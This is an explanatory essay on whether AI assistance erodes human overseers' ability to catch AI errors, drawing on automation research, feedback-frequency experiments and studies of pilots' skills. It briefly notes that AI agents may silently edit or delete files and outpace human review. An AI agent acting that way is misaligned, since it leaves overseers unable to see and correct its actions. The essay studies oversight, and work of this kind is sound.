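# Does AI assistance erode the skills people need to catch AI errors?

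## What does it take to catch an AI's errors?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means giving people the job of noticing when an AI system has gone wrong and stopping or correcting it. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and companies that sell AI products rely on it too. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) examines a promise OpenAI made when it announced an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own. OpenAI told users that they were "always in control" because the software asks permission before consequential actions. The overseer may therefore be a trained specialist or whoever is using the product.

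Human oversight of AI works only if the overseer can recognise an error. People have mostly acquired that ability by doing the work themselves, and AI systems now do much of that work. Industrial psychologists were already worrying about a similar problem with automatic controls in factories and aircraft in the early 1980s.

### What overseers do

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a loop. The overseer monitors the system, assesses whether its behaviour poses a risk, decides whether to act and, if so, intervenes, for instance by overriding an output or halting the system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), following earlier work, lists four things an effective overseer needs: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. An overseer with good intentions and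 the power to halt the system still fails if she cannot tell a bad output from a good one.

The skills needed to catch an AI's errors depend on the work. A programmer who reviews code written by an AI agent has to know the programming language, the purpose of the program, and what sound code for that purpose usually looks like, so that she notices an odd line. She then has to trace the problem to its cause, which may be several files away, and decide whether to accept the change, send it back or stop the agent. The volume of output makes this harder. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), agents produce plans, actions and intermediate results faster than people can meaningfully review them, and may silently edit or delete files along the way. Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a faithful guide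 to what it will do, or assuming that code is correct if it passes its unit tests, which are small automatic checks on parts of a program.

Gaube and colleagues give a detailed example of a radiologist checking an AI tool's reading of a head scan. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. The radiologist has to know the normal range of healthy brains, interpret whatever departs from it, and judge whether a wrong output endangers the patient enough to override it. If the tool has highlighted nothing, she gets no hint of where to look. Omissions are hard to catch in other professions too. *The oversight paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion article, describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI instead of drafting them. The article warns that such a lawyer may lose the ability to sense a strategic omission, a clause that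 should be in the contract but isn't.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew most of her examples from process plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Materials in these plants may have to change in a particular way over time, so control-room operators need to know what is normal at each stage. Problems are hard to diagnose because automatic controls can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can. Intervening also takes skill, since a clumsy correction can make the whole process oscillate.

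### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's paper reports no new experiment and draws on earlier studies of operators, memory and attention. She argues that a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and inefficient will automate whatever can be automated. People are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. They must also watch the machine and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced.

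Lack of practice becomes a problem when an operator has to take over. An experienced operator can bring a plant smoothly to a new level of output with a minimum of actions, while under an inexperienced one the process oscillates around the target. These physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a beginner. He will also struggle to tell whether a strange response comes from a fault in the plant or from his own misjudged correction. Knowledge fades in a similar way, since people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge held that a working understanding of a process develops only through using it and seeing the results. People retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises.

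The cases that reach the operator become harder because the automatic system handles routine conditions. People step in when something is already wrong and unusual action is needed, so they need more skill than average despite having had less practice.

A company may not notice any of this for years. The first people to monitor an automated plant used to run it by hand. Bainbridge reported "some concern" that the automated systems of her day depended on those people's skills, which later operators could not be expected to have. If she was right, a study of overseers who learned their trade before automation will understate the eventual damage.

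Bainbridge argued that asking people only to watch and to call for help does not avoid the problem, for two reasons. First, even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so an alarm has to monitor the system, and then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Second, the company installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, yet the company asks the operator to confirm that the system is working well. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) observes the same irony in AI, where the people whose imperfections a system is meant to overcome end up overseeing it.

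Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people. By her account, operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience on the job, so a system that fails often may keep its overseers in better practice than one that rarely fails.

How much of Bainbridge's argument applies to AI is less clear than the frequent citations of her paper suggest. Mitchell and colleagues apply it directly to AI agents. But many of her hardest cases require a response within seconds or minutes, and she ended by remarking that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. Someone reviewing a contract or a piece of code can often stop, look things up and run a test. They also have no manual dexterity to lose. Her claim that knowledge fades or never forms without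 use is still relevant, but only evidence from fields such as programming or radiology can show how strongly it holds there.

### Four ways to miss an error

Suppose an AI agent changes a company's billing program so that it charges a few customers twice, and the programmer responsible approves the change. She may once have been able to find such an error by reading the code, but lost that skill after two years of approving the agent's work. She may have learned to program with the agent and never developed the skill. She may have had the skill but trusted the agent and barely looked. Or she may have known how to check the code and done so carefully, but missed the error because the agent had made forty other edits while she was in a meeting and she no longer knew how the program recorded a payment.

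Writers on medical education use *deskilling* for the loss of a skill a person once had, and *never-skilling* for the failure to acquire a skill because the AI did the work that would have taught it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing the two terms together. *Automation bias* is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Losing *situation awareness* means losing track of the current state of things. Bainbridge recognized this last problem, noting that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

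Only deskilling and never-skilling are erosion of skill. A programmer who defers too readily, or who has missed the last forty edits, may be as skilled as ever. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) also distinguish between a reviewer who defers, an expert who has not followed the situation, and a reviewer whose competence has deteriorated. These problems need different remedies, since more practice will do little for a competent person who has stopped checking the AI's work, and a better summary of recent changes will not help someone who cannot read the code.

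The causes can reinforce one another, since a person who knows that her skill has faded has good reason to defer to the AI. Mitchell and colleagues discuss skill loss, deference and lost awareness as parts of a single decline. That may well describe working life, but it makes it hard to tell which of them led someone to miss a given error. Error counts alone have the same weakness. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model. We cannot tell from that figure whether the students lacked the knowledge or had it and did not use it. One way to find out is to give people comparable cases without the AI's answer and with enough time to adjust to working without it, because those who then do well already had the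 skill.

Deskilling and never-skilling also require different evidence. To show deskilling, a researcher has to establish that people could once do something they cannot do now. Never-skilling has no earlier level to compare with, so the researcher needs a similar group who learned without AI. Never-skilling can affect experienced people as well as beginners. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that a clinician with long general experience may still meet a condition she has never formed a working understanding of, and for that condition she is still a learner.

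### Why performance with help says little about learning

People often do better work with an AI than without one, but that tells us little about what they are learning. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as the relatively permanent changes in knowledge or behaviour that support later use, and performance as what an observer can measure during or immediately after practice. Feedback, fatigue or a burst of motivation can temporarily raise or lower performance without changing lasting capability.

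Practice scores can rank two methods in the wrong order. Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, describe an experiment in which people learned the names of imaginary persons. They saw each name once and were then tested on it three times. When no other names came between the tests, people recalled about 95% of the names during practice but only 33% on a final test half an hour later. When four or five other items came in between, they recalled about 43% during practice and 41% on the final test. The experiment shows why results obtained during practice cannot settle whether help harms learning, but it is not evidence that help does harm, because it varied the spacing of practice and not the amount of help.

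Poor performance can also hide learning. Soderstrom and Bjork recount a classic study in which rats explored a maze for ten days without reward and seemed to learn almost nothing. When food appeared on the eleventh day, their errors fell at once to about the level of rats that had found food there all along. They had already learned the maze but had no reason to show it until then.

Psychologists therefore wait before testing what people have learned. A *retention test* measures performance on the practised task after a delay long enough for temporary effects to wear off. Every group takes it under the same conditions, without the help that was available in practice. A *transfer test* changes the task or the surroundings to see whether the learning carries over.

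Both tests matter when reading research about AI. A programmer who loses her AI assistant will probably work worse that same day, if only because her habits are built around it. To show that she has lost a skill, a researcher would have to find that, even after time to adjust, she does worse at something she could previously do alone. Transfer is especially important for overseers, because many of the errors they need to catch will be new to them. Gan and Gan point out that when an automated checker fails because the work has changed beyond what it can handle, the people who take over face unfamiliar cases too.

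### Measuring detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem of signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how well people tell a signal from noise. When an overseer flags a real error, that is a *hit*. When she flags sound work as faulty, that is a *false alarm*. The hit rate is the share of all real errors that she flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all sound items that she flags. The sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two:

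d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.645. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound work therefore has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645.

The formula subtracts the false-alarm term because a reviewer can catch every error simply by rejecting everything, including all the correct work. Since z has no finite value at 100%, 99% serves as the example here. A reviewer who rejects 99% of errors and 99% of correct work scores 2.326 − 2.326 = 0, which means she cannot tell the two apart at all.

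Milder versions of this are harder to spot. On Gan and Gan's figures, the reviewer with a d′ of 1.645 could raise her hit rate from 50% to 78.9% by accepting 20% false alarms instead of 5%, without getting any better at telling errors from correct work. Likewise, a fall in hits after an AI tool is introduced might only mean that people have become less willing to flag errors. A study that counts hits but ignores false alarms cannot rule this out.

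The index assumes that the evidence from sound and faulty items follows two bell curves of equal width, and it needs many cases to give a precise estimate. With 100 faulty and 100 sound items, Gan and Gan put the standard error at about 0.25 for a reviewer like the one above, so a single test of that size could easily miss a modest decline.

The worry about AI and its overseers raises two questions. Does using AI make people worse at unaided detection, meaning finding errors without an automated checker? And if it does, do more of the AI's errors get through as a result? Either could happen without the other. People's own detection could decline while fewer errors escape overall, if the checker they have come to rely on catches more than they have lost the ability to catch. More errors could also escape with everyone's skill intact, because people had stopped looking.

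## Does guidance during practice harm later performance?

Researchers who study how people learn movements have worked for decades on a simpler version of the question of whether AI assistance weakens people's ability to catch errors on their own. They give some learners more help than others during practice, then test everyone without help. The help is usually *augmented feedback*, which is information about performance from outside the learner, such as a coach's correction or a time on a display. Researchers call feedback about the outcome of an attempt, for example that a movement took 40 milliseconds too long, *knowledge of results*. Learners also see, hear and feel their own movements, and much of the disagreement among researchers is about whether learners stop using those signals when they are given the result.

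### The predicted reversal

Frequent feedback can improve performance during practice but worsen it later, when the feedback is gone. Until the 1980s most researchers believed that more feedback meant more learning, but nearly all the experiments that seemed to support them had measured people during practice, while they were still receiving feedback. A 1984 review by Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter identified the few experiments that had tested people later and without feedback, and their results suggested the opposite. *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* (Schmidt and Shapiro, 1988) describes two groups of these experiments. In one, learners who received results on only 10% of their attempts made larger errors in practice than learners who received them every time, but smaller errors when tested on a later day. In the other, learners who received only a summary after each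 set of attempts did worse in practice than those who received results after every attempt, but afterward they kept their accuracy while the others lost much of theirs.

Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter explained these results with the *guidance hypothesis*. Frequent feedback steers the learner towards the target, which improves performance during practice, but the learner also comes to depend on it, which harms performance once the feedback stops. The hypothesis predicts that the group with more feedback will do better during practice but worse on a later retention test.

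The 10% experiments didn't control for the amount of practice. The experimenters told every learner the results of ten attempts, so people on the 10% schedule made a hundred attempts while people on the 100% schedule made ten. The extra practice could explain why the 10% group retained more.

Schmidt and Shapiro set out to correct this in work for the US Army, which wanted to know how to train marksmen. An instructor on a firing range can report every hit, but a soldier on a smoky battlefield may not see where the shot went. In their first experiment, 48 students moved a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, and tried to finish in exactly 550 milliseconds. Two groups each made 102 attempts, but one learned its time after every attempt and the other only after every third. In a test without feedback two days later, the second group had somewhat smaller errors, but the difference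 was not statistically significant, so the experiment gave only weak evidence that less frequent feedback helps when the amount of practice is equal.

Their experiment on summaries came out more strongly. Seventy-two students practised a similar movement 140 times, aiming for 1,000 milliseconds. They saw a graph of their times after every attempt, or after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts. During practice, the average bias, meaning how far a person's typical attempt fell from the target, rose from 22 milliseconds in the group with immediate results to 52 in the group that waited for 15. Ten minutes after practice the groups were about equal. Two days later the order had reversed, with a bias of about 51 milliseconds in the immediate group and 26 in the group that had waited longest. (The sentence that gives these two figures attaches them to the wrong groups, but the surrounding account makes the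 order clear.)

This is the predicted reversal, but it comes from groups of only 18 people and appeared on one of two measures. The groups hardly differed in how consistent they were from one attempt to the next. Schmidt and Shapiro considered consistency the better sign of skill because a learner can usually correct a bias after a try or two with feedback. The bias may matter more for oversight, though. Schmidt and Shapiro suggested that the people who were used to seeing their results often were drifting off target without knowing it.

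Carolee Winstein, a doctoral student in the same laboratory, used a harder task. Learners moved a lever to reproduce a pattern with three changes of direction, each at a set time, and then saw their own trace laid over the correct one. In 1990 she and Schmidt reported that people learned better when they saw their results less often, and researchers have often cited that paper in support of the guidance hypothesis.

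### How feedback could do damage

The most obvious mechanism is reliance. If a result follows every attempt, the learner can use it to decide what to do next and never needs another way of deciding. In an experiment that Lavery published in 1962, one group received both immediate results and summaries. They had all the information that the group that received only summaries had, yet they lost about as much accuracy afterwards as people who had received only immediate results, so a lack of information does not explain the loss.

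Feedback may also stop people from processing their own error signals. After a movement, a learner can notice how it felt, guess how far off it was, and compare the guess with the true result. Over many attempts, this should teach her what an error feels like. If she gets the result immediately, she has no chance to guess first. *Estimation of Error Followed by Knowledge of Results*, an experimental paper that also reviews this literature, describes three experiments in which Swinnen gave students a second mental task between attempts. The students learned the main task less well, as one would expect if learners use that interval to evaluate their last attempt.

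Frequent feedback may also provoke needless corrections. Nobody repeats a movement exactly, so a learner who adjusts after every small miss is partly responding to random variation. Van Leeuwen, de Groot and colleagues found something like this in *Effects of Concurrent Continuous Visual Feedback on Learning the Lane Keeping Task*. Thirty students without a driving licence practised staying in the middle of a lane in a simulator, 14 of them with a dashboard display that continuously showed their distance from the centre. The students with the display kept making small steering corrections. By the third training session, they held the wheel nearly still 28% of the time, compared with 33% for the others. The gap remained a day later, with the display switched off.

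The processing of error signals matters most for oversight, because people who check contracts or code without help must judge for themselves whether something is wrong. Oversteering is not a problem in that work. If feedback weakens people's ability to judge their own errors even in simple movements, there is some experimental support for the worry that AI assistance erodes the ability to catch errors.

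### Do learners become worse at judging errors?

*Error detection processes during observational learning* (2006) reports the experiment closest to an overseer's situation. Participants watched another person perform a timing task. Some heard the result of every attempt, and others heard the results of only half. On later tests, those who had heard fewer results were better at detecting errors, both in the other person's performance and in their own when they tried the task. Bruechert, Lai and Shea (2003) also reported that giving people results less often improves error detection, using a task where people try to produce a set amount of force.

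By contrast, Schorer, Cañal-Bruland and Cobley (2010) concluded that how often novices were told their results did not affect their perceptual learning or retention (*Frequency of knowledge of results does not influence perceptual learning and retention*). Perceptual learning means getting better at judging what one perceives. Most oversight work is closer to this than to moving a slide, so the result deserves some weight.

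Schmidt and Shapiro tried to strengthen error detection directly by asking some learners to guess their movement time before hearing it. They ran four such experiments and tested people two days later without feedback. In two, people who had guessed during practice did better than people who had not, although in one of these the benefit appeared only among men. In the other two, guessing gave no reliable advantage. Schmidt and Shapiro called the failures "puzzling and discouraging". Their possible explanation was that the comparison groups may have guessed too. In a questionnaire after another experiment, most of the people who had not been asked to guess admitted that they had done so anyway.

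Two of the four experiments therefore included a group that had little chance to guess, because its members could see the timer the instant the movement ended. In the first, with 78 students, this group was the least consistent two days later. Its attempts varied by 167 milliseconds, compared with 142 for people who waited eight seconds for the result and 103 for people who waited and guessed. In the second, with 60 students, the group that saw instant results had the largest bias, at 120 milliseconds, compared with 78 and 60 for the other two groups. But individuals differed so much that this difference was not statistically significant.

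A later experiment suggests why the findings on frequency have been so uneven. *Estimation of Error Followed by Knowledge of Results* describes a 2001 study in which Guadagnoli and Kohl gave learners results after either 100% or 20% of their attempts at a force-production task. Some people in each group had to estimate their own error first. Those who estimated and then received a result every time retained the skill best. Those who received a result every time without estimating did worst, and both 20% groups came in between. Silva and colleagues found a similar order among children aged 10 to 12 learning basketball free throws, with 33% as the lower frequency.

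These two experiments do not easily fit a simple rule that frequent feedback does harm. Learners who got feedback after every attempt performed best if they had committed to a judgement beforehand, and worst if they had not. Frequent feedback is useful to someone who has made a judgement because it shows how good each judgement was.

The benefit of estimating one's own errors is still uncertain. *Estimation of Error Followed by Knowledge of Results* reports an experiment with 52 students in which estimating helped at both 100% and 50% feedback, but its test statistics appear to imply about 80 independent observations, more than 52 people could provide in a simple comparison of groups. Barros and colleagues (2019) ran two experiments in *Examining the impact of error estimation on the effects of self-controlled feedback*. Learners who had to estimate their errors did best in the first, but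 the same tendency was not significant in the second, although people who judged their own errors more accurately in that experiment also learned more. *Can self-assessment and augmented feedback improve performance and learning retention* tested a skill closer to professional work, manipulating a patient's spine. A week later, neither visual feedback alone nor feedback combined with self-assessment had improved performance.

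### Help during the attempt

Most of these experiments withheld the result until the learner had finished. The evidence for dependence looks stronger for help that arrives while the learner is still acting.

Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite (1994), in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, compared two kinds of help for people practising a movement to a target. Half received physical guidance, which constrains the movement itself, and half received knowledge of results afterwards. Within each half, some people got frequent help throughout, while the experimenters gradually reduced it for others. The group with frequent physical guidance, the help that left learners least to do, had the poorest retention of the four. On a transfer test, both high-frequency groups were the least accurate.

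Feedback that runs continuously during a movement falls somewhere between guidance and feedback about the result. Schmidt and Wulf reported in 1997 that it impairs skill learning. In a more recent brain-imaging study, *Baseline GABA+ levels in areas associated with sensorimotor control*, people who saw feedback while they moved did better in training than people who saw it only after each trial, but did worse once the experimenters withdrew it.

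The driving experiment gave a milder result. In the last training session, students with the display kept within 10 centimetres of the lane's centre for 18% of the time, compared with 13% for students without it. A day later, both groups managed about 14%. The display improved accuracy only while it was on, but it did not leave students less accurate than those who had never used it. Its only lasting effect was their restless steering. *Acoustic spectral feedback in vocal learning*, a review of research on singers and other voice learners, describes a similar case. A group that trained for ten weeks with a live visual display did better than the control group during training, but scored about the same once the display was removed.

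Van Leeuwen and colleagues considered their findings support for the guidance hypothesis. The findings do support its claim that guidance inflates scores during practice. The hypothesis also claims that people end up performing worse than if they had practised with less help, but the driving and singing studies did not find this on their main measures of accuracy.

### What the studies show when combined

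McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2022) tested the reversal in *Meta-analysis of the reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning*, which pooled 75 comparisons from 61 papers, with 2,228 participants. They found that reducing feedback during practice had no significant effect on immediate or delayed tests. They also found no significant change in the effect from practice or an immediate test to a delayed test, which is where the reversal should appear. The results varied widely between studies, and none of the factors they examined explained why. Textbooks had long presented the reversal as well established, and a reader who saw only the successful experiments would conclude the same.

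*Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, a smaller preregistered analysis of the same question, reports effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Across 37 studies with 1,145 participants, reduced feedback had an advantage of 0.06 on immediate tests and 0.21 on delayed tests. The guidance hypothesis predicts an increase, but one at least this large would occur by chance nearly half the time (*p* = .47). The search found 74 eligible articles, but most did not report all the data needed for the calculation, so half the literature is missing from these figures.

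Neither analysis rules out an effect of feedback frequency. McKay and colleagues concluded that robust evidence is lacking, and estimated that the studies had far too few participants to detect effects of a realistic size. Their totals work out at about 30 people per comparison. With 15 people in each of two groups, an experiment is likely to detect a difference only if it is about one standard deviation or more. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.21 standard deviations would require more than 350 people in each group.

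Small studies also make published effects look larger than they are. When an effect is modest, a small experiment reaches statistical significance only if chance exaggerates the effect, and journals prefer significant results. This seems to have happened in research on *self-controlled practice*, where learners decide when to receive feedback or control some other part of their training. McKay (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Autonomy Support Predictions and Recommendations in OPTIMAL Theory*, combined 56 experiments and found an average benefit of 0.43. The published experiments showed a strong benefit and the unpublished ones almost none. When McKay, Yantha and colleagues (2022) corrected for this selection in their version of the analysis, the estimate fell to 0.11. Many of the same laboratories and methods produced the research on feedback frequency, so the early successes there may also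 be exaggerated.

McKay also ran an experiment on golf putting. A screen kept the 72 participants from seeing where the ball stopped, so they relied on the experimenters to tell them. Half got this feedback after every putt. The others got it after half their putts, often at first and less often later. The next day, the groups' putting did not differ significantly at either the practised distance or a longer one. This was again a small study, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence by itself that the two schedules work equally well.

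His second experiment did produce a reversal, but with a different kind of easy practice. He had 128 people throw darts with their weaker hand, half always at one target and half at three targets in turn. Those with a single target were more accurate during practice but less accurate the next day at a target that neither group had practised. As in the name-learning experiment that Schmidt and Bjork describe, the reversal came from how practice was arranged, not from the amount of help.

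### When more guidance helps

Another difficulty for the hypothesis is that its best evidence comes from very simple tasks, such as moving a slide in 550 milliseconds, which a student can learn within an hour. Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998), in *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, studied whole-body slalom movements on a ski simulator and found that frequent feedback improved learning. Fujii, Lulic and Chen (2016), in *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, reached the same conclusion after twenty volunteers practised an unfamiliar way of coordinating the joints of the arm, with sound providing the feedback.

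A likely explanation is that a beginner at a complex task already has too much to attend to. Harder practice helps people who have attention to spare, but those who cannot yet tell which part of a movement went wrong gain little from having to work it out alone. *Acoustic spectral feedback in vocal learning* cites a study consistent with this, in which visual feedback had a clearer long-term benefit for singers who started with poor pitch.

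An intermediate amount of feedback may also work best. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, people practised a balance task with feedback on none, 33%, 67% or 100% of attempts, and only the 67% group improved both immediately after practice and at the later retention test. The paper presents this as confirmation of the guidance hypothesis, which overstates the evidence. The hypothesis explains why the 100% group failed but not why the 33% group did too, and no group did better than the others on a different balance task.

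The design of the feedback matters too. Van Leeuwen and colleagues contrast their dashboard display with the vibration used in an earlier experiment by De Groot and others on the same lane-keeping task. The vibration depended on whether the driver had strayed beyond a set distance from the centre. This helped learners notice an error, but it did not indicate which way to steer, so they had to find the correction themselves. Learners trained with the vibration improved faster than those without it and also did better on the retention test.

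Reading a brain scan and reviewing a large program are complex skills, so the slide experiments are a poor basis for advising beginners in these fields to practise with less feedback. These beginners may need more feedback than people learning a simple movement, because they get less information from their own senses. A golfer can feel the stroke even when a screen hides the ball, but a lawyer who overlooks a missing clause usually feels nothing and may never learn of the mistake unless somebody tells her.

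### From feedback to answers

The larger obstacle to applying this research to AI is that AI often gives a different kind of help. In most of the feedback experiments, learners attempted the movement every time, and the experimenters varied only the feedback that followed. When an AI system drafts a contract or writes code, its answer replaces the person's attempt, so they may have no guess of their own to compare it with.

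Loss of practice is then a more direct threat than dependence on feedback. Schmidt and Shapiro's first experiment included a third group that made only 34 attempts, with a result after each. Ten minutes after practice, these students were less consistent than those who had made 102 attempts. Among the students who made 102 attempts, it made little difference whether they had received results every time or every third time. People who practise less learn less, whether or not the guidance hypothesis is true. If AI removes most of a trainee's attempts, the case for expecting never-skilling rests on this fact, and the disappointing meta-analyses do not weaken it.

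Among the experiments on movement, physical guidance is the closest equivalent to an answer from an AI, because it takes over part of the attempt. Winstein and colleagues found poor retention after frequent guidance, which suggests that guidance can harm later performance, but this was one experiment on reaching for a target. *Spatial scaffolds or spatial dependency* reviews a more recent case, augmented-reality systems that show piano learners what to play, sometimes in place of written music. The review argues that dependence is most plausible where these cues replace the notation and stay on all the time. But most of the studies it covers measured only how well people played with the cues visible, and it found no demonstration that learners generally become dependent on the cues or read music worse afterwards.

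The movement experiments are also limited as evidence about overseers. Their participants were mostly beginners who practised for about an hour and took a test within days. The results therefore bear on never-skilling, but provide very little evidence about whether a radiologist with twenty years' experience will lose her skills. The feedback in these experiments was also correct, so students who relied on the timer suffered only when the experimenters took it away. An overseer has to notice when the help itself is wrong. Someone who has stopped forming her own judgements would presumably be bad at that, but these experiments did not test it.

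Within those limits, the driving and singing studies give good reason to expect that people's results with an AI's help will overstate what they can do without it. The research gives much weaker reason to expect that people who used the help will end up worse than people who practised for just as long without it.

The research on guessing suggests that a programmer should get better at finding faults alone if she reviews a change and writes down what she thinks is wrong before reading an automated checker's findings. She is then in much the same position as the learners who estimated their error before hearing the result. She can compare her notes with the findings to see what she missed, and each comparison is practice at detection. A programmer who reads the findings first is more like the learners who saw the timer at once, and she should do worse at finding faults alone, even if she has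 read the same number of findings.

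## What did earlier automation do to skilled operators?

To test whether automation erodes an existing skill, researchers need people who once did a job by hand and have since spent years supervising a machine that does it, not beginners like those in the movement experiments. Airline pilots are the best-studied example. On a typical flight, an autopilot moves the controls and a computer follows the route, while the pilots monitor both. Lowy (2011), in *Automation in the air dulls pilot skill*, reported that safety and industry officials feared more deadly accidents because pilots had lost their hands-on instincts.

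### Flying by hand

*The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) describes an accident in which an Airbus crew returning to East Midlands airport in England decided to fly the approach by hand. They failed to select a setting that would have prompted them to descend, and ended up slightly too high, but with enough distance left to recover. The pilot then let the aircraft slow down too much, landed heavily and struck the tail on the runway. Investigators found no fault in the aircraft and considered the pilot's poor manual flying a significant contributory factor. We can't tell from an accident report like this whether automation was to blame, because the pilot may never have flown well by hand.

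Ebbatson tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fares airline in a simulator, with one engine shut down and without the autopilot, automatic throttle or flight director (a display that shows pilots which way to steer). They followed radio beams towards the runway in a crosswind, then abandoned the landing because of low cloud. Their total flying experience, which ranged from 500 to 17,900 hours, was not significantly related to any measure of how well they flew. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month kept a steadier speed on the way down (the correlation between number of approaches and variation in speed was −0.44).

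Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than manual flying over a whole career, but his figures support this only weakly. He seems to have tested recent practice more leniently, since a correlation of about −0.38 has a p-value of .005 there and .010 for career experience. With the same test for both, five of his 74 measures are related to recent practice and six to career experience, and chance alone would produce about four such results. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because pilots have some choice about when to switch the autopilot off, and those who fly well by hand may do it more often.

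A larger study avoids part of this problem. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) randomly selected 126 airline captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets and had them fly a similar approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and so have far fewer chances to practise landing, flew less accurately. Fleet predicted performance better than any other factor in the study. Recent practice was a significantly stronger predictor than total flying experience or time since flight school.

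These results are good evidence that long experience alone does not protect a pilot's manual skill. They are weaker evidence about the effect of automation, because long-haul pilots would get few landings even without an autopilot. The two fleets may also differ in other ways, such as the aircraft they fly.

Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, tested 30 airline pilots on basic manoeuvres flown using only their instruments. Their performance fell below the level required for an airline transport pilot certificate, and they rated their own skills higher than their test results warranted. Pilots must meet that standard to earn the certificate, so the result points to a decline, although Gillen did not have the pilots' earlier scores.

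### Keeping track and diagnosing faults

The most useful aviation study tested pilots' thinking separately from their control of the aircraft, because overseeing an AI system depends on keeping track of what is happening and diagnosing faults rather than on manual skill.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator for about five hours. The pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours, about a quarter of that time in aircraft without the computer that now handles most navigation. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director turned off. Even so, their hand-flying was mostly sound. While arriving at the airport with both systems off, they strayed from their course once in 48 opportunities. They missed their assigned speed seven times in 48, compared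 with four times when the autopilot was flying, a difference that could easily be chance. They had more trouble climbing away from an abandoned landing, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

The researchers then took away the navigation computer. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacon, which all 16 had learned in training but none still practised. Fifteen tuned the first beacon correctly, and 15 reached it, so they still knew how to operate the equipment. Their mistakes came later, when they had to work out where they were and what to do next. Four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

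In the last part of the study, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments and introduced three faults. They recorded whether each pilot said something was wrong, whether the pilot compared the suspect instrument with others in the cockpit, and whether the pilot identified the fault.

| Fault | Remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault |
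|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging behind the true altitude | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Heading indicator giving a skewed reading | 94% | 63% | 56% |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% |

The pilots nearly always noticed a problem, but many did not follow it up. Five never looked at the other altimeters, which were working correctly, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, all but one pilot let the aircraft slow until the control column shook to warn that the wings were about to lose lift. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added power. Half the pilots triggered at least four warnings.

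Similarly, a person overseeing AI might sense that a piece of code looks odd but approve it without tracing the problem. People in ordinary work may also notice less than these pilots did, because pilots tested in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

The study is small, and nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation. The evidence that they lost skill is fairly good for navigation, because all of them had once been trained to navigate by beacons. It is weaker for diagnosing faults. Instruments rarely fail even in older aircraft, so some pilots may never have been good at diagnosing these faults. Those who reported practising with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

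The researchers also looked at why some pilots did worse than others. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% of the time when it was not. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with only 16 pilots, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers' explanation is that pilots who follow along while the computer navigates keep their skills, and those who don't lose them. That may be right, but a generally inattentive pilot would also make more errors on the day of the test without having lost any skill.

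### How fast unused skills fade

Unlike Casner's study, an older experiment measured pilots' skills at two points in time. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots until they were proficient at flying by instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. Casner and colleagues report that the pilots still controlled the aircraft surprisingly well, but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of completed steps, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. The experiment did not involve automation, so it supports the idea that lack of practice alone harms thinking skills more than aircraft control.

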